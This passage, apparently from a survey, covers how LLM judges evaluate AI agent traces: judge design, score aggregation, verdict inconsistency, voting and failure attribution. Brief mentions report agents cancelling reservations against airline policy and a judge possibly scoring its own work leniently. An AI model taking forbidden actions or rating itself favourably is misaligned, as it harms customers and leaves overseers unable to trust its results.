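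With the single prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $0.82 per run at its highest reasoning effort. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $0.05 and agreed with people on 91.2% of subgoals, compared with 94.1% for Sol. Only OpenAI's models accepted a prompt with hundreds of screenshots, so a developer using another company's model might have to split the run.

The best design may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods on five models, using traces from agents that operate phone apps. No method was best in every case, and a simplified judge matched or beat more specialised ones, with accuracy of up to 90.9%.

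### Judges that gather their own evidence

Splitting a trace across several judge calls does not help if the trace lacks the evidence the judge needs. If the tracing tool did not store the payment tool's reply, a judge cannot tell from the trace whether the customer received $40. A judge with access to the payment database can look it up.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe such judges as a loop. At check t, the judge has notes sₜ, chooses an action aₜ and receives a result oₜ. It then updates its notes, and after T checks it gives a verdict ŷ:

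sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),  ŷ = g(s_T)

Here u is the rule for updating the notes and g is the rule for turning them into a verdict. For the refund, the judge might first query the payment database and find one refund of $40, then search the trace for the policy lookup, open that span and compare the policy with the delivery date. The judge never needs the whole trace in its prompt. The sequence of checks can be fixed in advance or depend on what the judge finds. Taking a vote among several models' overall scores would not qualify, because none of the models gathers evidence or checks a specific claim.

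According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Zhuge and colleagues found in 2024 that a judge of this kind agreed with human experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for simple judge prompts, and cut evaluation time from 86 hours to 2.

Later comparisons are less favourable. You et al. collected results on three datasets where the judge picks the better of two ready-made answers, and found no consistent advantage for judges that use tools or several cooperating models. TIR-Judge, which runs code, scored 83.7% on RM-Bench, about 10 points above the best ordinary judge, but 66.7% on JudgeBench, slightly below the best ordinary judge. The other four tool-using or multi-model judges scored between 45% and 52% on JudgeBench, close to guessing. But these were small models comparing finished answers, with no database to query, so the results are weak evidence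 about judging agents.

A judge with access to more evidence may still not use it. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on computer-use runs that nearly succeeded but broke one subtle requirement. Even a judge that could look back at earlier screenshots and actions might confirm that the requested output existed but miss an action that made the run unacceptable.

Each additional check also takes time and can introduce an error. You et al. warn that a judge may investigate the wrong claim or misread a tool's result, then carry the mistake into later checks through its notes. Tools can also have side effects. A judge that repeats `issue_refund` to see whether it works could pay the customer twice, so it should have read-only access to the payment database.

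### Turning step verdicts into a run score

A judge that checks steps separately produces many verdicts, and the developer has to combine them. By default, Madvil and colleagues' software marks a span as failed if any span inside it fails, so one failed step fails the whole run.

This rule magnifies false alarms. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and its errors are independent. The chance that a correct 20-step run receives at least one flag is

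1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so the judge fails 64% of correct runs. To keep that figure at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 390. In practice, a judge that misunderstands a rule may flag several steps of the same run, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs and lowers the 64%. Requiring two flags before failing a run would reduce it to 26%, but would also pass a run whose only error was a $400 refund.

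Even when every flag is correct, the rule can be too strict. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that a minor formatting error is worth recording but should not fail a run if it didn't affect the result. Their software can instead fail a run only when the share of failed steps passes a threshold, or ignore certain kinds of span. Neither option accounts for how serious an error was.

Averaging the step scores avoids failing a run for one small mistake, but it doesn't account for whether the agent repaired the mistake. For example, two ten-step refund runs can both average 0.9. In the first, the sub-agent mistakenly finds the toaster at step 2, a second search corrects this, and the customer gets $40. In the second, every step is correct until the last, when the agent refunds $400 instead of $40. If the second agent had also made ten correct but unnecessary lookups before paying, its average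 would rise to 0.95.

The average fails because the importance of an error depends on what happens afterwards. A judge that scores step 2 without reading later steps, as in *Counsel*, correctly marks it as wrong but cannot account for its repair in step 3. One remedy is another call that uses the later steps and the final state of the database to check whether each flagged error still affects the customer. The toaster search would then no longer count against the run, unless the agent had already promised the customer $60.

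Under Wang and colleagues' labelling rules, if an agent restarts or changes its method, annotators mark a subgoal as complete only in the final attempt. They normally record no progress for steps that only check finished work, so averaging progress over all steps would penalise an agent for checking its work.

Subgoal results can be combined in different ways, and the choice can change which agent ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the feasible subgoals overall, 93.1% against 86.7%, but the ones it missed were spread over more tasks. The 3-point difference in completed tasks could be due to chance, since each agent ran only once per task. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so it may have scored its own work too leniently. For a refund, the share of tasks with every subgoal complete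 is the better measure, because finding the right order doesn't help a customer who never receives the money.

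## Why a judge scores the same trace differently each time

A judge's output varies, like an agent's, because of random sampling and, even at temperature 0, rounding. Many judges write an explanation before their verdict, and an early change in its wording can lead to a different verdict.

Suppose the customer answers the offer of a $40 refund with "I suppose so". In one call the judge may accept this as the consent the policy requires and pass the run. In the next call it may fail the same run because the customer never clearly said yes.

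### How often two verdicts disagree

If the judge passes a trace with probability p and its calls are independent, two calls disagree when one passes the trace and the other fails it:

P(disagree) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If a judge passes a trace with probability p = 0.8, two independent calls disagree 32% of the time. They disagree half the time when p = 0.5, and about 2% of the time for a clear case with p = 0.99.

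Most disagreement between repeated calls to a judge on the same trace comes from borderline traces. Suppose a judge has a 99% chance of passing each of 90 traces and a 60% chance of passing each of another 10. On average, two calls disagree on 6.6% of the traces, and the 10 borderline traces account for almost three quarters of that disagreement.

Vague criteria make more traces borderline. "Did the agent read the policy before paying?" has a definite answer in the trace, but "Was the agent sufficiently empathetic?" leaves the judge to set a threshold, which can shift between calls. Jia and colleagues found this pattern when they scored the TRAIL research traces repeatedly. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

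α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Alpha was 0.93 for the efficiency of the run and 0.91 for the choice of tools, but lower for the quality of the plan and the logic of the steps.

Finer scales have more boundaries between scores, so a small change in a judge's estimate is more likely to change the score. If the estimate for a reply varies between 7.3 and 7.7 out of 10, the rounded score is sometimes 7 and sometimes 8, but the reply always clears a pass mark of 5. *PersistBench* (2026) had three different models score 30 samples. All three gave the same score 40% of the time on a 5-point scale and 13% of the time on a 10-point scale. When scores were grouped into broader buckets, agreement was 70% on the 5-point scale and 63% on the 10-point scale, so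 most of the extra disagreement was between nearby scores.

### Four studies of repeated judging

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open models the same judging prompts three times. On MT-Bench, where the judge reads two models' two-turn conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie, alpha, a measure of agreement across runs, ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of comparisons. On the other 38.7%, at least two of the three pairs of verdicts differed, so two runs of this judge disagreed on at least 25.8% of comparisons on average.

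In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The study's flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one for that question, averaged 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a few close questions produced most of the flips. At temperature 0, the judges' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

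Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a second attempt. That is probably too low, because the flip rate measures how often a verdict differs from the majority, not from another single verdict. Leaving ties aside, a flip rate of 13.6% means that between 14% and 24% of pairs of verdicts on the same item disagree. The study also randomised the order of the answers between trials, so the flip rate includes any effect of order.

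*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) defines the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 user requests from the Arena-Hard benchmark, ten times each at temperature 0. The flip rate was 6.4%. All ten runs agreed on 40 of the requests, and on the other ten requests, 32% of pairs disagreed. The same model won overall in every run.

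In the full test, with 500 requests and ten models, the flip rates on the same comparisons were 4.9% for Gemini, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The true rates may be higher, because the provider could have returned stored replies to some of the repeated prompts. Gemini's top three models were the same in every run, but Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. A judge that picks the same winner every time may therefore still rank the other models differently.

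*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0. In that paper, a "position flip" is a verdict that changes when the two answers swap places, so the position flip rate doesn't measure the same thing as the other flip rates.

The definitions matter because the same judge can have very different rates under each. The table shows what each measure would give for a judge that returns one verdict 80% of the time and the other 20%:

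| Measure | Study | Judge with p = 0.8 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts outside the majority | Yagubyan | 20% | 13.6% at temperature 1 |
| Pairs of verdicts that disagree | Ayyagari | 32% | 6.4% in the pilot, 4.9% in the full test |
| Three verdicts not all the same | Haldar and Hockenmaier | 48% | 38.7% for the most consistent judge |
| Verdicts that change when the answers swap places | Norman and colleagues | Depends on the effect of order | Median of 9% on MT-Bench |

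As with repeated agent runs, a stable total can hide many individual changes. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) ran GPT-4.1 twice at temperature 0 on 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. The outcome changed between win, tie and loss on 106 prompts (21.2%), but the total score moved by only about one point, which is similar to what chance would produce. If each change were worth half a win in a random direction, the total would typically move by 0.5 × √106 / 500, or about 1.0 percentage point.

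### Swapping the answers or changing the judge

Repeating an identical prompt measures judge noise. Swapping the order of two answers tests for position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict each time an identical prompt was repeated, but would change its verdict after every swap.

Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges this way. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts after a swap on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. Some of these changes are noise, since a judge that varies on identical prompts will also sometimes change its verdict after a swap. A developer needs to test both identical and swapped prompts to isolate the effect of order.

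A judge's verdicts may depend on the wording of its prompt, even when it scores one trace at a time and there is no order to swap. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Yorke made a larger change, asking for the verdict without any reasoning and dropping several other instructions. The share of prompts whose outcome changed was then 28 percentage points higher than in an unchanged rerun, and the total score fell by 4.1 points.

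Results that stay the same every time one judge model is run can still change when a different model is the judge. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other, for instance because its developer sells it as the stronger model. Twelve of the expectations held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another, and suggests that some of the criteria were too loosely defined.

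### Repeated judging of agent traces

Most of this evidence comes from judgments of short answers. The few studies that repeat judgments of fixed traces have mostly found less variation, even though a trace contains many more details that a judge might notice in one call and overlook in the next.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini judge 2,160 airline and retail runs from τ²-bench twice each at temperature 0.4. The two pass/fail verdicts matched on 98.2% of the runs. The judge in CoworkerBench, which also gave pass/fail verdicts, was about equally consistent.

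Im's figure is high partly because the judge passed nearly everything. The published counts imply a pass rate of about 95%, and two unrelated sets of verdicts with that rate would match about 90% of the time. The judge still did much better than chance, but it might have been less consistent on a more even mix of good and bad runs.

Averages over many conversations also vary little when the scoring is repeated. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored the same multi-turn dialogues three times and found very small standard deviations for most models. These were standard deviations of mean scores, and a mean can stay the same while individual verdicts change. For voice agents, Bogavelli and colleagues attribute between 5.5% and 37.5% of the variance in judge-graded scores to the judge, and a larger share to differences between repeated conversations.

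### Clearer criteria and coarser scales

Rewriting a vague question is often the easiest way to reduce this variation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that describing the criteria in more detail made judges' scores substantially more consistent, and that asking for reasoning helped further.

Assessing one requirement at a time can also bring different judges' scores closer together. In *RubricEval* (2026), three judges scored the same answers from one model. When they checked the whole list of requirements at once without reasoning, the scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they assessed each requirement separately and gave reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

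However, a clearer criterion can still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a language model to rewrite the parts of a rubric on which judges disagreed most, without consulting human ratings. The judges then agreed more with one another, but not more with people. For the refund, a developer could replace "the customer gave clear consent" with "the customer wrote the word yes". Verdicts would become very consistent, but the judge would fail every run in which the customer consented by writing "go ahead".

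The best number of points on a scale is less certain. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* found that a 5-point scale was modestly more reliable than a 3-point one, and that 7 points did not consistently improve on 5. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that scores from 0 to 5 agreed best with human scores and scores from 0 to 10 agreed least, even where the judges were consistent. A pass/fail scale has only one boundary, so fewer traces change their score, but each change covers the whole scale, compared with a tenth of it for a change from 5 to 6 out of 10.

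### Majority votes

A developer can also call the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each call is correct with probability q and the calls are independent, the majority of three is correct with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If a judge has an 80% chance of being correct on each independent vote, the majority of three votes is correct with probability 0.8³ + 3(0.8²)(0.2) = 0.896, or about 90%. But if the judge is correct only 20% of the time, taking the majority of three votes lowers the chance of a correct verdict to about 10%.

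Majority voting can raise a judge's accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose a judge is correct 80% of the time on each of 80 traces and 20% on each of another 20. A single call is correct 68% of the time on average, and a majority vote of three calls is correct 74% of the time. With more votes, accuracy approaches 80%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right about the 80 traces and wrong about the 20.

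Voting also does little for the closest cases. If q = 0.55, 3 votes raise agreement only to 57% and 11 votes to 63%. Yagubyan found the same pattern in practice. On average, 11 votes were enough to match the majority of all 50 trials 95% of the time, but on the less stable half of the questions even 50 votes were not enough. These percentages measure agreement with the verdict the judge gives most often, not accuracy, although Yagubyan describes the mismatches as incorrect outcomes.

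Haldar and Hockenmaier compared majority votes with human labels on SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning sampling off left accuracy 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, which is within the normal variation between runs, so it makes the verdict repeatable but not more accurate. On Mohammadi's refund traces, a majority of three did not help, because when the vote missed an invented promise, all three calls had usually missed it.

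### Panels of different models

A panel of different models would be more useful than repeated calls to one judge if the models made different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

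The judges often made mistakes on the same questions. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, and when all nine gave the same answer, it was correct only 91% of the time.

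The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer may not know in advance which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel was better, on average, than a judge chosen at random.

Judges of agent traces may share more or fewer of their errors than judges of sentences do, but they will certainly share some if they all receive the same incomplete evidence. For example, if an agent handling a refund looks up the policy but the trace omits the lookup, nine different models may all fail the run for skipping it.

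### Consistent judges and correct judges

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be biased. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias. When it judged pairs in both orders, the first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from the roughly 50% expected without bias.

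Im's judge was consistent but usually too lenient. Its two verdicts matched on 98.2% of the runs, but it agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. Since the benchmark can also be wrong, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs themselves. Their labels for whether the agent had handled the task correctly, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, agreed with the benchmark about 82% of the time and with the judge 58% of the time.

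In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent changed the database when it should not have, for example by cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy in its prompt. A rule that checked only whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred caught all 11, although it could not have distinguished a $400 refund from a $40 one.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it correctly failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that humans had labeled correct in every respect. Repeated calls would not have revealed the first judge's leniency or the second's strictness. A developer needs runs with known correct verdicts to detect such errors and correct a pass rate for them.

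## Identifying the step that caused a failure

When a grader fails a run, the developer needs to know what to fix. If the sub-agent finds the toaster order and the customer gets $60 instead of $40, the developer could improve the search tool or tell the support agent to check the product before paying. The better choice depends on which agent made the mistake that caused the failure. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run.

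### Decisive errors

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step by imagining a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, keep everything before it, and replace it with a correct action. The run then continues differently and becomes τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if

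Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure. In the toaster run, correcting the lookup would lead to a $40 refund. Correcting the support agent's offer would also lead to that refund, if the agent noticed the wrong product and asked for a second search. The lookup came first, so the sub-agent is responsible.

This definition depends on what happens after the correction, and Zhang and colleagues assume that later actions change as needed "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this assumption means a harmless mistake can count as the decisive error. Suppose the sub-agent's first search finds the toaster, its second search corrects the mistake, and the support agent later refunds $400 for the kettle. If someone fixes the first search and every later step is also correct, the run succeeds, so the first search is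 the earliest decisive error. The annotators avoided this result by looking for the most serious mistake, the one that led directly to the failure.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the corrected run as one in which the system executes again from that step. The agent would then probably still refund $400, so the first search would not count. But under this definition, a run with two independent mistakes may have no decisive error. If the agent refunds the wrong amount to the wrong card, fixing either mistake alone still leaves the customer with a bad refund. *DCFA* (2026) covers such cases by blaming the mistake whose correction reduces the failure most. Agents also vary from run to run, so a developer has to rerun the system many times to test a correction.

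### The Who&When dataset

To test automated attribution, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks are questions that require web searches and other tools. A program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of GPT-4o agents for each of 126 questions, and these teams produced 126 of the failures. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialist agents, such as one that browses the web. The hand-built system's traces are much longer. They average 52 steps, compared with 9 for the algorithm-generated teams, according to Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*

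Three experts divided the failures among themselves. For each failure, they named one agent and one step, explained the mistake, and noted any doubt. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and discussed those until everyone agreed. Each expert then checked another's work.

The annotation took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. If an agent had searched the web and returned nothing useful, for example, the annotator had to visit the same pages to check whether they contained the information. The labels are expert judgments of what a correction would have achieved, not results from corrected runs.

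### Three ways to search a trace

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using an LLM judge to find the error:

- **Whole trace at once.** The judge reads the task and the full trace, then names the agent and the step in one response.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads one more step at a time and decides whether that step contains a mistake. It stops at the first mistake it finds.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats until one step is left. A 32-step trace takes five decisions.

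The table shows how often GPT-4o named the right agent and the right step without knowing the correct answer to the question:

| Method | Agent, algorithm-generated | Agent, hand-built | Step, algorithm-generated | Step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
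| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Without the correct answer, all three methods found the right step in the algorithm-generated traces less often than random guessing would. Giving the judge the answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy on these traces to 25.5%, but made little difference on the hand-built traces, where its accuracy was 7.0%. Averaged over both kinds of trace, with and without the answer, the best method for identifying the agent that caused the failure was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 20.6% for random guessing. The best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing.

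Reading the whole trace helps a judge identify the agent that caused the failure, because it can compare all the agents and see how the run ended. The judge may still choose the wrong step, since each agent usually acts several times. A judge that reads step by step has to decide whether a mistake caused the failure before it has seen whether the agent corrects it.

Failed runs often contain several mistakes. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 per run. Of the errors other than the decisive one in each run, the agent later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect. A judge that stops at the first error it finds will often stop before the decisive one and attribute the failure to the wrong agent.

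Even so, the step-by-step method named the right step most often in three of the four comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the judge considering one step at a time, which makes a single detail easier to find than in a long text. The method also looks for the earliest mistake, as the labelling rule requires.

False alarms limit this advantage on long traces. The decisive error comes after an average of 3 steps in the algorithm-generated traces and 15 in the hand-built ones. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the earlier steps, and its errors are independent, it reaches the decisive error without a false alarm in 0.95³ ≈ 86% of runs after 3 steps, but only 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46% after 15. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy.

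A developer may not need the exact step. On the hand-built traces, the judge that read everything at once came within five steps of the label 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the step-by-step judge. But that range spans eleven steps, about a third of a typical 32-step trace, so chance explains much of the improvement over requiring the exact step.

Combining two methods helped more. The judge first read the whole trace to choose an agent, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. On the hand-built traces, this raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, but it also raised token use from 88,000 to about 149,000 per trace.

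### Totals over many failures

Counting how often a judge blames each agent across many failures can be more useful than any single diagnosis. In the 58 Magentic-One failures, the human annotators most often blamed the agent that browses the web, and so did all three automated methods. Two of the three methods also correctly identified the two agents most often responsible. A developer could therefore have known to start with the web agent, even though the judge usually named the wrong step.

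Totals can be right because wrong diagnoses partly cancel. Suppose the sub-agent caused 70 of 100 failed refunds and the support agent caused 30, and the judge names the right agent 60% of the time in both cases. It blames the sub-agent for

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54

failures and the support agent for 46. The order is correct, but the gap has shrunk from 40 failures to 8.

The totals can mislead if the judge's mistakes skew towards one agent. Suppose the judge tends to blame whichever agent issues the payment. It correctly attributes all 30 of the support agent's failures, but only 28 of the sub-agent's 70. It blames the support agent for the other 42, so the support agent appears to cause 72 failures and the sub-agent only 28. The Magentic-One result is encouraging, but it comes from one system in which one agent caused the most failures, so a method that always blamed the busiest agent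 might also have done well.

### Showing the judge what each agent read

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full prompt it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of Who&When's failures from these records. The paper introduces TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures whose traces include each agent's input, instructions and tools, as well as the system's code. The failures come from CaptainAgent (85), Magentic-One (91) and SWE-Agent (44). SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, but its planning and tool-use components count as separate agents in this dataset.

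The best method that only read the trace used GPT-4o as an agent that could scan the output of all steps and open the full input of any one. When it also had the correct answer, or the test results for coding tasks, it identified the agent responsible for the failure 65.9% of the time and the responsible step 30.3% of the time. Without the answer, these figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

Hiding the inputs and system information lowered accuracy from about 66% to 54% for identifying the responsible agent, and from 30% to 17% for identifying the step. Much of the difficulty in earlier tests may therefore have come from missing evidence. An agent's name and output often suggest its role in a failure, but finding the mistake can require knowing exactly what the agent had read.

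With full inputs, reading the whole trace at once identified the responsible agent more accurately than going step by step (62.2% against 60.9%), and also the failing step (28.1% against 16.7%). The usual result for steps in Who&When is the opposite. Chen and colleagues suggest that going step by step did worse here because the prompts became too long toward the end of the traces.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One runs. The judge located 8% of mistakes made in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. If the orchestrator divides a task badly at the start, the problem may not be visible until a search fails many steps later, whereas a late mistake often directly contradicts something in the trace.

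### A different rule for blame

TraceElephant also assigns responsibility differently. Its annotators looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to check earlier work and misses an error, they blame that agent, because the run was still recoverable until then.

Suppose the support agent's instructions require it to compare every order with the customer's complaint. The sub-agent returns the toaster order, and the support agent offers $60 without checking. Under Who&When's rule, the sub-agent is at fault because correcting its search would have made the run succeed, while under TraceElephant's rule the support agent is at fault because it was supposed to catch the mistake. Both answers are useful, but the first leads to fixing the sub-agent's search and the second to fixing the support agent's check.

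The rule still requires judgment. If it is applied strictly, failure in this run becomes inevitable only when the money leaves the shop's account, because the support agent could notice the toaster at any time before that. The annotators have to decide which check was the agent's responsibility, and the agents' instructions may not make this clear.

### Checking a diagnosis by running the agent again

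TraceElephant includes the software needed to rerun each system, so Chen and colleagues could test the judge's diagnoses. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps and described what a correct step would have produced. The software then replayed the run, changed the input at the suspect step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and let the agent continue for three steps. If those steps matched the description and the old problem did not return, the result supported the diagnosis.

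Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about 7 more correct diagnoses among 220 failures. Agent accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.7%.

The replay stopped after three steps because chance increasingly affected longer replays, and because many systems failed later even after a useful correction. It therefore tested only whether a change improved the next few steps, whereas a decisive error is defined as one whose correction rescues the run. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the related difficulty that changing one step often alters later prompts, tool results and cooperation between agents, so different corrected versions of the same run can point to different causes.

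### Newer methods

Several methods from 2026 perform much better on Who&When than the original three. Some prompt a judge to trace how an error spread, and others use a model's internal calculations instead of its written answer.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the first approach, with GPT-4o as the judge. The method starts at the step where the failure becomes visible, such as the reply telling the customer to expect $60. It works backward through the steps whose information contributed to that step, then forward again, noting where each error entered, which steps passed it on, and whether any step corrected it. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. Each search proposes up to two candidate steps. In a final call, the judge considers whether repairing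 each candidate would have prevented the failure.

In the toaster run, the method should identify the lookup as the cause of the failure, because the offer and the payment only carry the wrong order forward. Both of the method's searches contribute to its accuracy. Removing the search for spreading errors reduced step accuracy on the hand-built traces from 32.8% to 1.7%, and removing the search for loops reduced it from 50.0% to 33.3% on the algorithm-generated traces.

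Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues feed the trace to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, instead of asking the judge for a diagnosis. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each step. They use a separate set of failed runs to find the main patterns in how activations vary. Ordinary steps tend to match a selected group of these patterns, so a step that matches them poorly gets a high error score, Sᵢ.

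The steps after a mistake can look even more unusual than the mistake itself. To correct for this, the method passes part of their scores back to the earlier steps they depend on:

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Here γ controls the size of the correction, and Bᵢ is a weighted average of the scores of all later steps. The weights come from the model's attention, which measures how much each earlier step influences the processing of a later one.

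For example, suppose the toaster lookup scores 3, reading the policy scores 1, and the $60 offer scores 4. The policy step depends entirely on the lookup, and the offer depends 80% on the lookup and 20% on the policy step. For the lookup,

B = (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 4) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.3

With γ = 0.6, the lookup's score rises to 3 + 0.6 × 2.3 ≈ 4.4. The policy step's score rises to 3.4, while the offer's stays at 4 because nothing follows it. The method now selects the lookup as the cause of the failure instead of the offer. This correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the algorithm-generated traces, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the hand-built ones.

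The paper describes the method as working without step labels. The runs that supply the patterns have no such labels, but the researchers used a smaller set of labelled runs to choose settings such as γ and the group of patterns.

Jin and colleagues trained a small network on the activations of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, using 1,496 failed runs in which the erroneous step was labelled and 1,044 successful runs. The network learns to rank the labelled step above every other step in the same run.

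### Current accuracy

The next table compares step accuracy on Who&When for methods that did not receive the correct answer:

| Method | Model | Traces tested | Algorithm-generated | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | All 184 | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | All 184 | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| One simple prompt (Qi and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | All 184 | 46.8% | 27.6% |
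| Tracing how errors spread (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | All 184 | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Activations and attention (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | A random half | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Jin and colleagues' trained network, tested on 182 of these traces, reached 45.4% accuracy on the short ones and 33.3% on the long ones. Both figures are higher than earlier results.

A better model accounts for as much of this progress as a better method. Claude Opus 4.6 with a simple prompt found only 4 fewer errors than Liao and colleagues' method on the 126 algorithm-generated traces and 3 fewer on the 58 hand-built ones, differences too small to show which approach is better. Combining a newer model with their method may not be simple. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three newer open models, accuracy on the algorithm-generated traces fell to about 40%, perhaps because they had developed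 their prompts with GPT-4o.

More recent models do slightly better still when prompted directly. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 identified the correct step in 50.8% of algorithm-generated traces and 35.7% of hand-built ones, and the correct agent in 66.7% and 82.1%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest step accuracy on the algorithm-generated traces (52.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest on the hand-built ones (39.3%). The paper does not state whether the models received the correct answer. The percentages imply that the test used only about 63 algorithm-generated traces and 28 hand-built ones, so 39.3% means 11 correct out of 28, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 58%.

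Results for a single method can vary just as much between studies. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) introduced CHIEF, which maps the dependencies in a trace and tries to identify which correction would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues list its published step accuracy as 45.6% on algorithm-generated traces and 29.3% on hand-built ones. Jin and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek V4 Flash and got 39.8% and 24.1%, while Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and got 25.9% and 14.9%. A new method's lead over an older one may therefore depend on how well the researchers reproduced the older one.

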